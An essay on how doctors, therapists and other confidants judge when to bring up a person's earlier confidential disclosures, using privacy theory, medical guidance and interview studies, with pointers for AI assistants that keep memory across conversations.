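# How doctors, therapists, lawyers, clergy and financial advisers decide when to bring up past disclosures, and what AI assistants with memory could borrow

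## What deciding to bring up a past disclosure involves

People tell doctors, therapists, lawyers, clergy and financial advisers personal things in confidence, and they often come back to the same professional later about something else. The professional must then decide whether to mention what they heard earlier. Suppose a man once told his doctor that he drank heavily for about a year after his divorce. Six years later he makes an appointment because he sleeps badly. The drinking may have a lot to do with the bad sleep, or nothing. He may expect the doctor to mention it or hope never to hear of it again, and the doctor can't easily find out which without mentioning it.

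What the man told his doctor is a disclosure, something personal told in confidence, and the doctor is his confidant. Most rules and theories about confidences cover whether the confidant may pass a disclosure on to someone else. They give much less guidance on whether the confidant should bring it up again with the person who made it. Professionals have had to work that out within their own fields. The makers of AI assistants now have to as well, because many assistants keep facts about a user from one conversation to the next.

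### Five things a confidant can do with a disclosure

"Remembering" covers several acts that are easy to run together. The doctor can:

- keep the disclosure, by writing it in the chart or just not forgetting it
- recall it, when the man walks in or the chart comes up on the screen
- use it silently, for instance by avoiding a sleeping pill that mixes badly with alcohol, without saying why
- raise it, meaning mention it again to the man himself
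- tell a third party, such as his new wife or his employer

*Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026) separates permission to keep a fact, permission to use it in a particular setting, and permission to make that use visible. Permission for one doesn't imply permission for the others. The paper draws on interviews with 14 users of AI companions and similar characters (chatbots that people talk to for company or role-play). One user wanted the companion to ask before using anything it remembered. Another cared mainly about being able to mark stored facts as wrong or out of date. A companion could satisfy both, since one wish concerns using facts and the other concerns correcting them.

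If the doctor acts on the note about the man's drinking without mentioning it, he gets safer treatment and is spared embarrassment. But he also loses the chance to say that he stopped drinking six years ago, or that the note belongs to another patient. And if he had asked the doctor to drop the subject, he might reasonably object to its secretly influencing his treatment. Guo and colleagues make this point about AI companions, arguing that a user who forbids a topic has not agreed to its covert use.

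### Wrongful mention and wrongful silence

The doctor can go wrong by raising a disclosure that should have been left alone (wrongful mention) or by failing to raise one when the person needed it raised (wrongful silence).

Much of the evidence on the harm done by bringing up a past disclosure when one shouldn't is indirect, and comes from studies of what patients withhold. For *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information* (2018), Levy, Scherer and colleagues asked 4,510 US adults in two online panels whether they had ever avoided telling a clinician any of seven kinds of relevant fact, such as not taking a prescription as instructed. In the younger panel 81% had, compared with 61% in the panel of people over 50. The most common reason was not wanting to be judged or lectured, given for 82% of the withheld items in the younger panel and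 64% in the older one. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* (2019) covered abuse, sexual assault, depression and suicidal thoughts. Between 40% and 47.5% of people who had experienced at least one of these had kept at least one from their clinician, most often out of embarrassment.

Neither survey asked about clinicians raising old disclosures, and the panels weren't random samples of the public. Still, they suggest that a badly judged mention could discourage patients from disclosing more. If the man hears "are you drinking again?" as the start of a lecture, he will probably withhold the next thing he would have told the doctor.

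In interviews with people who have used drugs, much of the harm they describe comes from staff knowing about their drug use, whether or not anyone mentions it. After almost ten years off the drugs that destabilised her, one patient quoted in *Perceived healthcare stigma among patients in opioid substitution treatment* said of clinicians that "it is still the first thing they notice." A woman in *Emergency department care experiences among people who use substances* described staff who "pull up your form and see you're an ex-addict" and then judge. Patients in *Stigma from healthcare professionals and care-limiting behaviors* recalled contempt, and sometimes rough treatment, once staff knew about their substance use. A doctor who keeps quiet has therefore not necessarily spared the patient anything. It is unclear how far this applies to a man with one bad year in his past, because people in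 treatment for addiction probably face a heavier stigma.

The most obvious harm from wrongly staying silent is worse help. If the drinking has come back and the doctor never brings it up, the man may go home with the wrong pill, or with advice about screens and caffeine that misses the cause. Silence can also annoy people who feel they disclosed something for nothing. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), Taheri, Carrington and colleagues interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about AI assistants. One had told an assistant about their muscular dystrophy, and when they later mentioned feeling unwell, it suggested they get up and take a walk. Their reaction was "You idiot, you know this stuff about me." Strictly, the assistant failed to use the disclosure rather than to bring it up, and using it silently would have fixed the problem. Seven of the 12 were glad when an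 assistant carried such information forward, because it saved them from explaining themselves again.

Silence can also make people feel that they don't count. In *Deliberate memory display can enhance conveyed value* (Pintea and Ray, 2025), students played employers who watched a job candidate's video, turned her down and recorded feedback for her. Other students then rated how much the interview seemed to have mattered to the employer. Employers asked to show that they remembered details scored about as well as those asked to tell her the interview was valued. Only 29% of those trying to convey value referred, unprompted, to anything specific the candidate had said. This gives some reason to think people underrate the effect of showing that they were listening. But the details in this study were work experience and qualifications. Pintea and Ray note that remembering someone's transgressions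 is unlikely to please them in the same way, and a year of heavy drinking is closer to a transgression than to a qualification.

The two errors also differ in how often anyone notices them. Patients notice an unwelcome mention at once and can complain, but they usually never find out when a mention they needed wasn't made. A profession that learned only from complaints would probably bring up past disclosures less and less often.

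### Contextual integrity

Contextual integrity is a well-developed account of when personal information ends up where it shouldn't. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum introduced it in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and restated it, with some second thoughts, in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019). *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, an article critical of the theory, still calls it a dominant theory of privacy, if not the dominant one, among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science. Researchers have also based tests of AI memory on it, including one whose abstract the security writer Bruce Schneier reprints in *LLMs and Contextual Integrity*.

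The theory starts by denying that privacy means secrecy. Information about people has to move for clinics, schools and friendships to work at all, and what matters is whether it moves appropriately. Social life divides into contexts such as healthcare, education or family, each with its own roles, activities and purposes, and each has norms about who may tell what to whom. A complete norm has five parameters:

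- the subject, whom the information is about
- the sender
- the recipient
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information moves, such as "in confidence", "with the subject's consent" or "as the law requires"

Nissenbaum insists on stating all five, because changing any one of them can make an ordinary flow of information objectionable. A street camera picks up the same information as passers-by, but it removes the condition of reciprocity, because you can see passers-by and can't see whoever is watching through the camera. Defending the camera on the grounds that passers-by could see you anyway overlooks this difference.

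To test for a violation, the evaluator describes the new flow in these terms and compares it with what people expect under the norms of the context. Any mismatch is a violation on the face of it. Nissenbaum's example is a priest who reveals a congregant's confession to a third party. But some new flows are improvements and some old norms are bad, so the evaluator also asks whose interests the flow serves, how it affects wider values such as freedom and fairness, and whether it promotes the purposes of the context. Established norms get the benefit of the doubt, but the answers to these questions can override them. According to *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025), a privacy norm is legitimate to the extent that it supports the ends and values of its context.

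Here is the drinking disclosure in three versions:

| Parameter | The man tells his doctor | The doctor tells his employer | The doctor raises it with him |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | the man | the man | the man |
| Sender | the man | the doctor | the doctor |
| Recipient | the doctor | his employer | the man |
| Type of information | past drinking | past drinking | past drinking |
| Transmission principle | in confidence | confidence broken | in confidence |

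The middle case is easy, but the theory is harder to apply in the last column, where the recipient is the person who made the disclosure. They learn nothing new about themselves, and nothing has leaked. Some norms still restrict what information reaches the person it is about. Nissenbaum quotes one from US health privacy rules, under which patients can see their psychotherapy notes only with the psychiatrist's prior approval.

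Someone might also mind hearing what they already know. As long as neither the doctor nor the man brings up the drinking, both can get on with the appointment as if it weren't there, but once the doctor mentions it, the man has to respond, even if only to dismiss it.

The subject and the type of information are the same as before, so the main things that can have changed are the purpose, the audience, the place and the time.

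The man talked about his drinking to get through a crisis, and now he has come about his sleep. Those purposes are close enough that bringing up the drinking would probably make sense to him. It would be much harder to explain if he had come for a travel vaccination. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) gives a starker example, in which health information someone gave an AI assistant while seeking medical advice turns up when they want help with an email to a colleague.

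A change of audience is the only change that directly alters one of the five parameters. If the new wife is sitting in on the appointment, she is also a recipient of anything said to the man, so bringing up the disclosure would tell a third party.

Place seems to matter mostly because it affects who can overhear and what roles people are in. A doctor who runs into the man at a school fair, for example, is meeting him as another parent. Nissenbaum warns against treating contexts as locations, since being in a hospital corridor doesn't make a conversation medical.

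Nissenbaum's scheme has no separate parameter for time, so a time limit would have to be part of the transmission principle, as a condition like "for as long as this lasts". Taheri and colleagues read their interviews along these lines, as showing that the assistant's memory took disclosures people had made for one task and one moment and made them permanent and available everywhere. People seldom state a time limit when they confide something, so the confidant has to guess at it years later. One AI companion user whom Guo and colleagues interviewed was happily singing karaoke when the companion asked "are you okay?", two days after a low mood. Another thought that if a companion had to remember a passing mood at all, a week was enough.

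The most useful part of the theory for this problem may be its appeal to the purposes of a context. Nissenbaum argues that if patients fear their information will reach the wrong parties, they may lie to doctors, switch doctors or stay away, which defeats the purpose of healthcare. She is concerned with disclosure to outsiders, but her argument also applies to a doctor who shames patients by bringing up what they said before. On this reading, the doctor should raise the drinking if that serves the purpose of the appointment and doesn't make the man less willing to talk next time. The right answer could therefore differ between professions, because people go to a priest, a lawyer and a doctor for different things.

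Contextual integrity evaluates flows of information, so it doesn't cover silent use. When the doctor picks a different pill without mentioning the disclosure, no information moves. The computer scientist Anupam Datta, who worked on formalising the theory, has urged adding a sixth parameter for use. Nissenbaum wrote in 2019 that she was increasingly persuaded, though her reason concerned companies acquiring data by buying other companies.

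### Need-to-know

The need-to-know rule is much simpler: people get only the information their present task requires. Many people apply it to what they share about themselves, without any theory. One wheelchair user interviewed by Taheri and colleagues had worked for the same employer for five and a half years without ever naming the condition that put them in the wheelchair. They never named it to ChatGPT either, though they mentioned the wheelchair when they wanted ideas for accessible outings, and their symptoms and medications when they had pneumonia.

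The US privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires hospitals, insurers and others it covers to take reasonable steps to limit their use and disclosure of health information to what the purpose at hand requires. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explains this "minimum necessary" standard in *Minimum Necessary Requirement*. A hospital has to work out which staff need which kinds of information for their jobs. It can handle routine requests by a standard protocol, but it has to review unusual ones individually.

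The minimum-necessary standard doesn't determine whether the doctor should mention the drinking, because it doesn't apply to disclosures to the patient. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) exempts "uses or disclosures made to the individual". The standard also doesn't apply when one healthcare provider discloses information to another for treatment. Under the standard, then, the doctor may say as much or as little to the man about his own history as seems right.

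HHS explains in an FAQ, *Won't the HIPAA Privacy Rule's minimum necessary restrictions impede the delivery*, that the minimum necessary standard exempts disclosures between providers for treatment but still covers a provider's own internal use of records for treatment. In practice, the standard rarely restricts the treating doctor, because a hospital may adopt a policy that gives clinical staff access to entire records. The standard can therefore affect who recalls the drinking, but it doesn't govern whether they bring it up.

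The idea behind the standard can still guide what the doctor brings up, with one adjustment. The man already knows about his drinking, so the doctor has to ask whether the present task requires them to discuss it, and how much of it, rather than whether he needs the information. Asking "Does alcohol come into this at all?" may be enough, without mentioning the divorce.

### Whose information it is

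The communication scholar Sandra Petronio approaches confidences from the side of the person who confides. *Regulating the Privacy of Confidentiality* (Petronio and Reierson, 2009) sets out her theory, communication privacy management, in six principles. People believe that they own their private information and that they therefore have a right to control it. They control it with their own rules, which depend on things like culture, motives and the risks they see. Anyone they tell becomes a co-owner with responsibilities, and ideally the two negotiate shared rules about who else may know. People often negotiate badly or not at all, so the rules sometimes fail, which Petronio calls "boundary turbulence".

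Co-ownership describes the doctor's position fairly well. The patient shared the information, but the doctor isn't free to treat it as their own. According to the CPM Center, the theory's research centre at Indiana University, people who confide something still expect to keep total control over it. That would explain why even a private, well-meant mention of the man's drinking can bother him, since this time the doctor chose when to bring it up.

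But the theory's negotiated rules are mostly about outsiders. Petronio and Reierson define them as rules for passing information to third parties, and they quote the philosopher Sissela Bok's account of confidentiality as a duty to protect confidences against third parties. They allow for cases where several people know something but aren't free to discuss it with one another, as in families. The doctor and the man could be in that position without having agreed to it. If the doctor had asked six years earlier, "do you mind if I check in with you about this in future?", they would now have a rule to follow.

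Privacy rules also go out of date. Petronio and Reierson mention that divorcing couples can't keep the ones they had while married. Something similar probably applies to a patient who disclosed something during a crisis and is now well.

### A rough calculation

None of these theories tells the doctor how to weigh a likely benefit against a likely hurt. A simple sum can help. Let p be the chance that the disclosure matters to today's request, and B the benefit of mentioning it if it does. Let q be the chance that the mention is unwelcome, and H the harm if it is. Then mention the disclosure when

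p × B > q × H

The numbers below are invented, with benefit and harm on the same arbitrary scale.

| Situation | p | B | q | H | p × B | q × H | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| He sleeps badly | 0.3 | 10 | 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | mention it |
| He wants a travel vaccination | 0.02 | 10 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.2 | 2 | leave it |
| He sleeps badly, and his wife is in the room | 0.3 | 10 | 0.9 | 8 | 3 | 7.2 | leave it for now |
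| He sleeps badly, and the doctor asks every such patient about alcohol | 0.3 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.6 | 2 | leave it, and ask the usual question |

With the values in the top row, mentioning the drinking is worthwhile once p is above 0.2, so the drinking doesn't have to be the probable cause of the bad sleep. The bottom row shows that B has to be the extra benefit over the next best option. If a routine question would get most of the same information, bringing up the old disclosure adds little. A mention can also be both unwelcome and useful, so the calculation includes the harm whether or not the drinking turns out to matter.

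This is an aid to thought, and no profession uses it as its rule. It also assumes that the mention is permissible. In Guo and colleagues' procedure for AI companions, value elsewhere can't make up for a failed check on accuracy or permission. If the man has said "please don't bring that up again", a large B isn't enough to override his request. Where permission is unclear, the companion asks one question that is easy to decline and doesn't reveal the content, though Guo and colleagues admit that even this can be an unwanted reminder.

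The doctor also has to guess all four numbers and will probably get H most wrong, because part of the harm is what the man decides not to say at later appointments, which the doctor never hears about.

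## Physicians: raising a patient's history when it bears on today's problem

A general practitioner (GP), or family doctor, sees the same people for years about unrelated complaints, so an old disclosure can become relevant at almost any appointment. Suppose a woman who was feeling low told her GP three years ago that a relative had abused her when she was a child and that she was drinking heavily. This winter she comes in three times, first with a cold, then with abdominal pain that the usual tests don't explain, and then about the pain again, this time with her partner in the room. The GP remembers both disclosures, and both are in her record.

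The professional codes give the doctor a lot of discretion. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the UK, has detailed guidance called *Confidentiality*. It defines disclosure as passing information to anyone other than the patient, so it doesn't cover mentioning the abuse to the woman herself.

The duties that do apply are more general. The GMC's *Good medical practice* says doctors must take account of a patient's history, including relevant psychological and social factors, when they assess a condition. It also expects them to respect privacy and communicate sensitively, though it adds that kindness doesn't mean withholding relevant information because it may upset someone. *Get to know Good medical practice 2024* describes these standards as a framework to apply with judgement, not a set of rules. The decision to raise a patient's history therefore depends almost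 entirely on what the doctor thinks is relevant. He can also take account of the woman's history without mentioning it.

The American Medical Association (AMA) is more specific about abuse. In its ethics opinion on violence, it tells physicians to ask about physical, sexual and psychological abuse routinely as part of the medical history, to consider abuse as a possible factor in medical complaints, and to discuss any suspicion of it sensitively. This guidance establishes that physicians should ask about abuse, but not how often they should return to the patient's answer.

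### History that has to come up for safety

Doctors have the least discretion when they prescribe. The GMC's *Deciding if it is safe to propose, prescribe or provide medicines* requires them to "have or take" an adequate history first. The history must cover past bad reactions to medicines, other medical conditions, and recent use of other medicines, including illegal drugs and medicines bought online.

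A doctor with a full record would still need to ask what a patient drinks now, though the word "have" might suggest otherwise. The GMC also tells doctors to consider whether their information is reliable enough, and a three-year-old note about drinking is poor evidence of current habits.

The table applies this reasoning to the kinds of history a GP might hold. The rows on reactions and other drugs follow the GMC's list fairly directly, and the rest are inferences from the general duties.

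| What the GP knows | When it has to come up | When it can usually wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A bad reaction to a medicine | Before prescribing that medicine or a related one | When he prescribes nothing |
| Use of other medicines or illegal drugs | Before prescribing anything that could interact with them | When he prescribes nothing and the symptoms don't point to them |
| Heavy drinking | Before prescribing anything riskier with alcohol, or when alcohol could be causing the symptoms | A cold that needs only rest |
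| A past suicide attempt | When she seems low or in crisis, or before prescribing something dangerous in overdose | A visit about something else, with no sign of distress |
| Childhood abuse | When she or a child may be in danger now | Most visits, until it might help to explain the problem |

The urgent question about suicide risk is whether the patient is having thoughts of ending her life now. A doctor who is worried about her can ask this without first discussing an attempt from years ago, although that attempt is a reason to ask sooner.

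A doctor can also act on some history without discussing it. If the woman's pain calls for an intimate examination, the GP can explain each step, ask before going on and make it easy for her to stop. He could do the same for every patient, so doing it doesn't reveal that he has her history in mind.

### The cold, and updating the file

At the first visit the abuse has no bearing on the problem, and the drinking matters only if the GP prescribes something. He might still want to know whether she is drinking, since he may not see her again for a year, but finding a way to ask is difficult.

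*Australian general practitioner perceptions of the detection and screening of at-risk drinking* (Tam, Zwar and Markham, 2013) reports on focus groups with 19 GPs and trainees at four Sydney practices. Nearly all thought it was important to find out which patients drank too much, but many saw asking as a threat to the doctor-patient relationship. The hardest case was a patient whose complaint seemed to have nothing to do with alcohol. One doctor said someone with a cold "might be a bit affronted" to be asked about drinking if the doctor couldn't find a way to lead into it.

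Asking was easier with a new patient, during a health check, or when filling in the computer record. One doctor routinely updated everyone's smoking and alcohol entries and told patients, "I'm just doing a refresh of your file." The doctor said patients were quite happy to answer.

This probably works because it gives a reason for the question that has nothing to do with the patient. The doctors in these groups were afraid of seeming to moralise, and updating the whole file doesn't single anyone out. It also lets the GP ask the woman with the cold "How much are you drinking these days?" She can then say that she stopped two years ago, without having to defend herself as she would if he asked "Are you still drinking heavily?" He doesn't have to mention the conversation in which she first told him, either.

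The method has weaknesses. The doctors in Sydney thought patients commonly understated their drinking, and a quick question during paperwork won't fix that. Some doubted they could help much once they had an answer: "I'm bad at doing anything about it," one said. Tam and colleagues also didn't interview any patients, so we have only the doctors' impressions of how patients felt.

Some clinics have no routine for asking about alcohol or drugs. McNeely, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Barriers and facilitators affecting the implementation of substance use screening*, interviewed 67 patients, doctors and other staff at such clinics, mostly in New York. Doctors there tended to ask at a first visit or when a patient's complaint gave them a reason to. They recognized that a new patient may not feel ready to tell a stranger, and that habits change after the first visit. Some patients might never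 be asked. An annual update would catch many of these people if doctors did it with everyone.

### The unexplained pain

The doctor has to bring up the drinking at the second visit, because alcohol can directly cause abdominal pain and affects which painkillers are safe. The Sydney doctors found drinking easier to discuss when a symptom or an abnormal blood test led to it, so this visit is also a better time to raise it than the visit for the cold.

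The abuse is harder to judge. It may be related to the pain, but no test will show whether it is, and bringing it up could hurt her. Rønneberg, Mjølstad and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptions of the medical relevance of patients` stories*, studied how GPs think about this. They held three focus groups with 18 Norwegian GPs, 11 men and 7 women, all of whom supervised medical students. Each session began with the true story of "Anna", who was harassed throughout her childhood because her father was an enemy soldier, and who had many health problems as an adult. The moderators then described research linking childhood difficulties to later illness and asked the doctors to respond.

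A few doctors, often among the most experienced, took it for granted that such stories mattered to their work. "I know a lot of Annas," one said. Most were ambivalent. They doubted that a hard childhood could cause what one of them called "real" physical disease, but they often did connect it with unexplained physical symptoms. So even they might have suspected a link in this woman's case.

The doctors differed more over who should bring up a painful story. The ambivalent ones were willing to work with it only if the patient explicitly asked them to and seemed able to change something. Some thought it was usually best for patients to leave such stories behind and wrong for the GP to raise them. One wanted to get patients to stop "gnawing on the same old bone". Another doctor in the same group thought repeating the stories could help people live with their problems, and was content to act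 as a safety valve.

Some doctors wanted to ask but didn't know how. One said it felt "like I'm about to open a wasp's nest", and worried about taking too long or retraumatising the patient. The difficulty extends beyond Norway. The RCGP (2025), the professional body for British GPs, promoted a resource on talking about child sexual abuse because frontline professionals can find it "a scary thing to bring up".

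When patients had turned down an invitation to explore a possible connection, the doctors rarely tried again. Some took the refusal as a sign that the patient lacked insight. Those who wanted to try again struggled to think of a different approach. One of the confident doctors handled this better. He thought the patient had to be in charge, but he had also noticed that the answer to a question sometimes came at a later visit, after it had "ripened". If so, a patient who says no may only mean "not today". The doctor can only find out by raising the subject again, but doing so at every visit would not respect the patient's answer.

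Most of this discussion concerned stories the doctors hadn't yet heard. The woman has already told hers, so the GP wouldn't be prying if he brought it up. But she may well assume that he has already thought of the connection, and he may not have. Rønneberg and colleagues mention an earlier study by their group, in which many GPs who knew about stressful events in a patient's life had hardly considered how those events might affect the patient's health. If the woman and her GP each wait for the other to raise the subject, it may never come up.

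He could say something like: "You told me once about some hard things from when you were young. That sometimes plays a part in pain like this, and sometimes it doesn't. Would you like to talk about it, or leave it for now?" He shows her that he remembers without repeating the details, and makes it easy for her to decline. He should also keep looking for physical causes and tell her so, or she may take him to mean that the pain is all in her mind.

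Doctors sometimes keep quiet for reasons other than protecting the patient. For *To give the invisible child priority*, Gullbrå, Smith-Sivertsen and colleagues (2014) held focus groups with 27 Norwegian GPs about patients with children who had a mental illness, an addiction or a serious physical disease themselves. Since 2010, Norwegian law has required health staff to ask such patients about their children and to see that the children get information and follow-up. Some of the GPs still avoided the subject because they were short of time, or feared adding to a parent's guilt or losing the patient to another doctor. Gullbrå and colleagues concluded that whether a child got help often depended on short-term convenience. If the woman with the pain has children, they also have a stake in whether her GP asks about the drinking, and they aren't there to object if he doesn't.

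### Asking again about trauma

Trauma-informed care assumes that any patient may have been through something terrible and that the way a clinician asks about it can do harm. Some direct evidence of what being asked is like comes from New South Wales, Australia, where state policy has midwives ask every pregnant woman a set of personal questions, including whether anyone hurt or abused her as a child. Nurses ask again after the birth.

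For *Digging over that old ground* (2013), Rollans, Schmied and colleagues sat in on these appointments. They watched 34 women with midwives and 20 of them again with nurses after the birth, and interviewed most of the women separately. Most women found the questions acceptable and understood why they were asked. But they had come to hear about the baby, and in 25 of the 54 appointments the woman visibly reacted, for instance by raising her eyebrows or turning sharply. Women with a history of trauma or loss found it distressing to tell the story again. One who had previously had postnatal depression said she could feel the old anxiety coming back.

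Several women were annoyed at having to repeat what they had already told the service. When a midwife asked one woman to describe her childhood abuse, she replied, "Isn't it in my file from last time?" The midwife hadn't read it, so the woman reluctantly told her again. Another woman wanted staff to "just open my file instead". These women wanted staff to read the file first and then ask only what they still needed to know. Their complaint suggests that making someone retell a story can be worse than letting her know you remember it.

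How staff asked also mattered. One woman had been dreading any question about past pregnancies because of a recent termination, and she cried when it came. Her midwife told her, "you don't have to talk about it," and she left feeling that she could tell her story to anyone. After the birth, she saw a nurse she found insensitive and came away upset. Women who had recently answered the questions during another pregnancy were more relaxed. One woman who had not recently answered them thought staff should have told her beforehand what they were going to ask, which would take almost no effort.

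Patients who are asked a question also come to expect help. One woman struggled with how to say that she had once planned to end her life. Staff told her a social worker would call, but nobody had called two weeks later.

The staff in this study were midwives and nurses, most of whom were meeting the women for the first time. A GP who heard the original disclosure has an easier job, because they can start from what the patient has already told them.

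### The partner in the room

At the third visit, the GP should not mention the abuse or the past drinking unless he already knows that the woman is happy for her partner to hear about it. The GMC tells doctors to agree with patients what they may share, with whom and in what circumstances, and to record the answer. It also warns against accidental disclosure, such as confirming what a relative already suspects. If the partner asks, "It's the drink, isn't it?" and the GP replies, "We've talked about that before," he has disclosed her past drinking.

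But he may need to know about the drinking before he prescribes, and an answer she gives in front of her partner may not be reliable. He also has to consider whether someone is hurting her now. NICE, which sets standards for care in England, has a *Quality standard* on domestic violence that calls for staff to ask people with signs of abuse about it in private. So he needs some time alone with her, but asking for it could look like an accusation.

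A routine helps here too. Safer Families' *Suggested Scripts to ENGAGE*, written for maternity care, has staff say that part of the visit will be one to one and add, "We do this with all our patients." It also suggests offering the partner time alone. As with the refreshed file, the explanation is honest only if the practice sees every patient one to one.

A companion can learn of the patient's disclosure from the computer screen as well as from the doctor. NHS BSW ICB's *Guidance on recording domestic abuse in the electronic medical record* (2021), from the health service in Bath, Swindon and Wiltshire, tells practices never to let a companion see the record. Staff should write down who came with the patient and check printed summaries before handing them over, because an abuser may read them. An abuser often doesn't know that the victim has told anyone, and finding out by accident puts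 the victim in more danger. The guidance wasn't written for patients like the woman in this example, who disclosed abuse from childhood, but her GP can't tell by looking at her partner whether it is safe for the partner to know.

### How the record brings things up

So far the GP has been the one deciding. Much of the time nobody decides, because the old disclosure is already on the screen.

Most electronic records open on a problem list, a summary of the patient's conditions. If "alcohol misuse" is on it, every clinician who opens the file sees that before the patient has explained why they came, so it matters a good deal whether an entry still counts as active. For domestic abuse, NHS BSW ICB recommends keeping it as a major active problem until the abuse is resolved or the patient presents it as something in the past. This gives weight to the patient's own view, though the guidance also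 warns that abuse doesn't necessarily end with the relationship and can affect health for a long time.

Clinicians also copy old notes into new ones to save time. This came up in focus groups with 27 American patients, doctors and medical teachers, reported in *Guidelines for Patient-Centered Documentation in the Era of Open Notes* (Vanka, Johnston and colleagues, 2025). One trainee doctor said that patients change over five years but the social history in their notes often doesn't. The trainee had also seen "polysubstance use disorder" carried from note to note without anyone saying what it referred to. Patients said they had to correct the same mistakes at appointment after appointment.

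Since April 2021, US federal rules have given nearly all patients online access to their clinicians' notes, a practice known as open notes. In England, the GP contract has required practices since November 2022 to show patients with online accounts every new entry in their records, according to NHS England. A patient could open the note from an appointment about a cold and find her childhood abuse mentioned there because someone had copied it in.

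Open notes also make it harder for a doctor to use a past disclosure without the patient finding out. If the GP avoids a painkiller because of his patient's drinking and records the reason, she can read it that evening, so he might as well tell her during the appointment, when she can correct any mistake.

Vanka and colleagues cite research in which patients who read their notes felt more involved in their care and better prepared for visits. But in one study they cite, covering three US health systems, one in ten patients had felt judged or offended by a note.

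Rollans and colleagues describe two women who were harmed by wrong entries in their records. One told a student midwife that a former husband, who lived abroad, had been violent more than two years earlier. The student recorded the violence as current. Within a day of the birth, a social worker came to question the woman about her present husband, and she then refused all further visits. The other woman had mentioned some past anxiety, which no doctor had diagnosed, and then found it on her card as a history of mental health problems. Staff kept asking her about it, and she felt it was "a dirty mark against my name". She wished the midwife had asked her what to write.

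The advice that Vanka and colleagues drew from their groups would have prevented both mistakes. The parts that bear on old disclosures are:

- Check old history with the patient before writing it down again. One patient suggested the words "I have all this down. Is that right?"
- Leave the social history out of notes for visits it has nothing to do with.
- Keep trauma brief. One trainee's rule was to record the type of trauma, when it happened, who did it and what the patient went through, without graphic detail or quotation.
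- Put nothing in the note that you didn't discuss.
- Write that a patient "reports" something, and avoid "claims" or "denies".

These findings are preliminary. The groups were small, and the researchers stopped while participants were still raising new points. The participants also disagreed about how much detail to include. Some patients wanted a full account of the visit, and others would have settled for a line saying that they had discussed a challenging topic.

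Vanka and colleagues' advice on quotation conflicts with the British guidance, which tells GPs to record domestic abuse in the victim's own words. The two are meant for different readers. Vanka and colleagues' advice is for notes that patients will read at home, while NHS BSW ICB wants GPs to hide every entry about domestic abuse from online access, mainly in case the abuser sees it. Hiding an entry also prevents the patient from checking it for mistakes. NHS England tells GPs to discuss any decision to restrict access with the patient.

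### Old labels and continuity

Some doctors prefer to keep such things out of the record. The GPs in Sydney were reluctant to label anyone's drinking, partly because insurers might see the label and partly because they didn't want to seem judgemental. The Norwegian GPs often remembered painful stories that they had never written down, which one called "the shadow files".

They have a point. Vanka and colleagues cite studies in which the wording of a note changed clinicians' attitudes to the patient, with consequences for care. One of their own participants found "morbidly obese" in every note, even after losing weight, when the actual problem was an infection caught in hospital. Similarly, a new doctor who reads "childhood abuse, alcohol misuse" before meeting the woman with abdominal pain may decide too early what kind of pain she has and miss her gallstones.

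But a shadow file helps only while that doctor is there. When he retires or goes on holiday, she has to tell the whole story again to someone new, which is what the women in New South Wales complained about. The GMC supports sharing records on safety grounds, because patients may be at risk if the people treating them lack relevant, accurate and up-to-date information.

All three Norwegian groups agreed that this work depended on trust, and several doctors said that knowing someone for years also let them spot small changes. One doctor knew that a patient loved going to his cabin, so when the man mentioned that he hadn't been there much that autumn, the doctor asked why. "A stream of revelations" followed, without anyone having to bring up anything painful first.

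Much of the objection is to the wording of these entries and how long they go unchecked. "Alcohol abuser" is a judgment of the patient. A doctor can instead write "Drinking heavily three years ago when depressed; says she now drinks at weekends", which records what happened, when, and that somebody has asked since. This keeps most of what the next doctor needs and is less likely to prejudice him. It won't satisfy a patient who doesn't want the entry there at all, like the woman with the mark against her name, and a hurried doctor may still notice only the word "drinking".

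It is hard to tell from these studies how far the benefit outweighs the bias. They record what doctors, midwives and patients said about raising old history, and none compared the health of patients whose doctors raised it with the health of patients whose doctors didn't.

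## Therapists: waiting for the client and choosing the moment

GPs usually have to fit old history around whatever the patient came in with. In therapy, the old history is often what the client came to work on, and therapist and client expect to meet again next week. Voutilainen, Rossano and Peräkylä (2018) point out in *Conversation analysis and psychotherapeutic change* that therapist and client don't have to finish a topic in one session, because they can take it up again later. A therapist can therefore wait longer than a GP can, but can also wait too long without noticing.

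Suppose a man in weekly therapy for panic attacks says, in the last two minutes of session 4, that someone assaulted him when he was a student. By session 12, he hasn't mentioned it again. The therapist remembers it, but she doesn't know whether he has said all he wanted to say or has spent two months waiting for her to ask.

### The last two minutes of session 4

Therapists call it a doorknob moment when a client discloses something important just as a session is ending. The usual advice is to acknowledge what the client said, agree to come back to it, and open the next session with it. The therapist could say, "I'm glad you told me. Two minutes isn't enough for this, so can we start with it next week?" The therapist should also check that the client isn't in danger now and will be all right getting home.

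In *Doorknob Moments*, published in Psychiatric Times, the psychiatrist Daniela Gitlin defends ending sessions on time even after a last-minute disclosure. She thinks the approaching deadline prompts the disclosure, and that patients have often spent most of the hour working up to it and may be too tired to want a response. She also thinks running over would make her unpredictable and suggest that she doubts patients can pull themselves together without her. When a patient sobbed at the end of a session that she was losing her job, Gitlin told her, "We'll figure it out, but not today," and offered an extra session the following week. She responds immediately in emergencies. When another patient, putting on her coat, said she had swallowed a month's supply of lithium two hours earlier, Gitlin called an ambulance.

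Gitlin argues from her own practice and a loose comparison with the two halves of the brain, so this isn't strong evidence that running over does harm. The woman who lost her job also sorted out the crisis herself before the next session, which a man with an old assault on his mind probably can't do. But there is a good practical reason to stop on time, because a therapist who starts asking about the assault with two minutes left may have to send him out in the middle of the story.

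It matters more for the therapist to open the next session with what the client said as he was leaving, because then the client doesn't have to find the nerve twice. But he may have spent the week regretting it. Gitlin warns her patients in advance that at some point they will be upset by something they revealed at the end of a session. So the therapist should offer to discuss it: "You told me something serious as you were leaving. Would you like some of today for it?" If he says no, she can ask whether he'd like her to bring it up again or would rather do it himself. They would then have an agreed rule, which Petronio and Reierson say people seldom negotiate.

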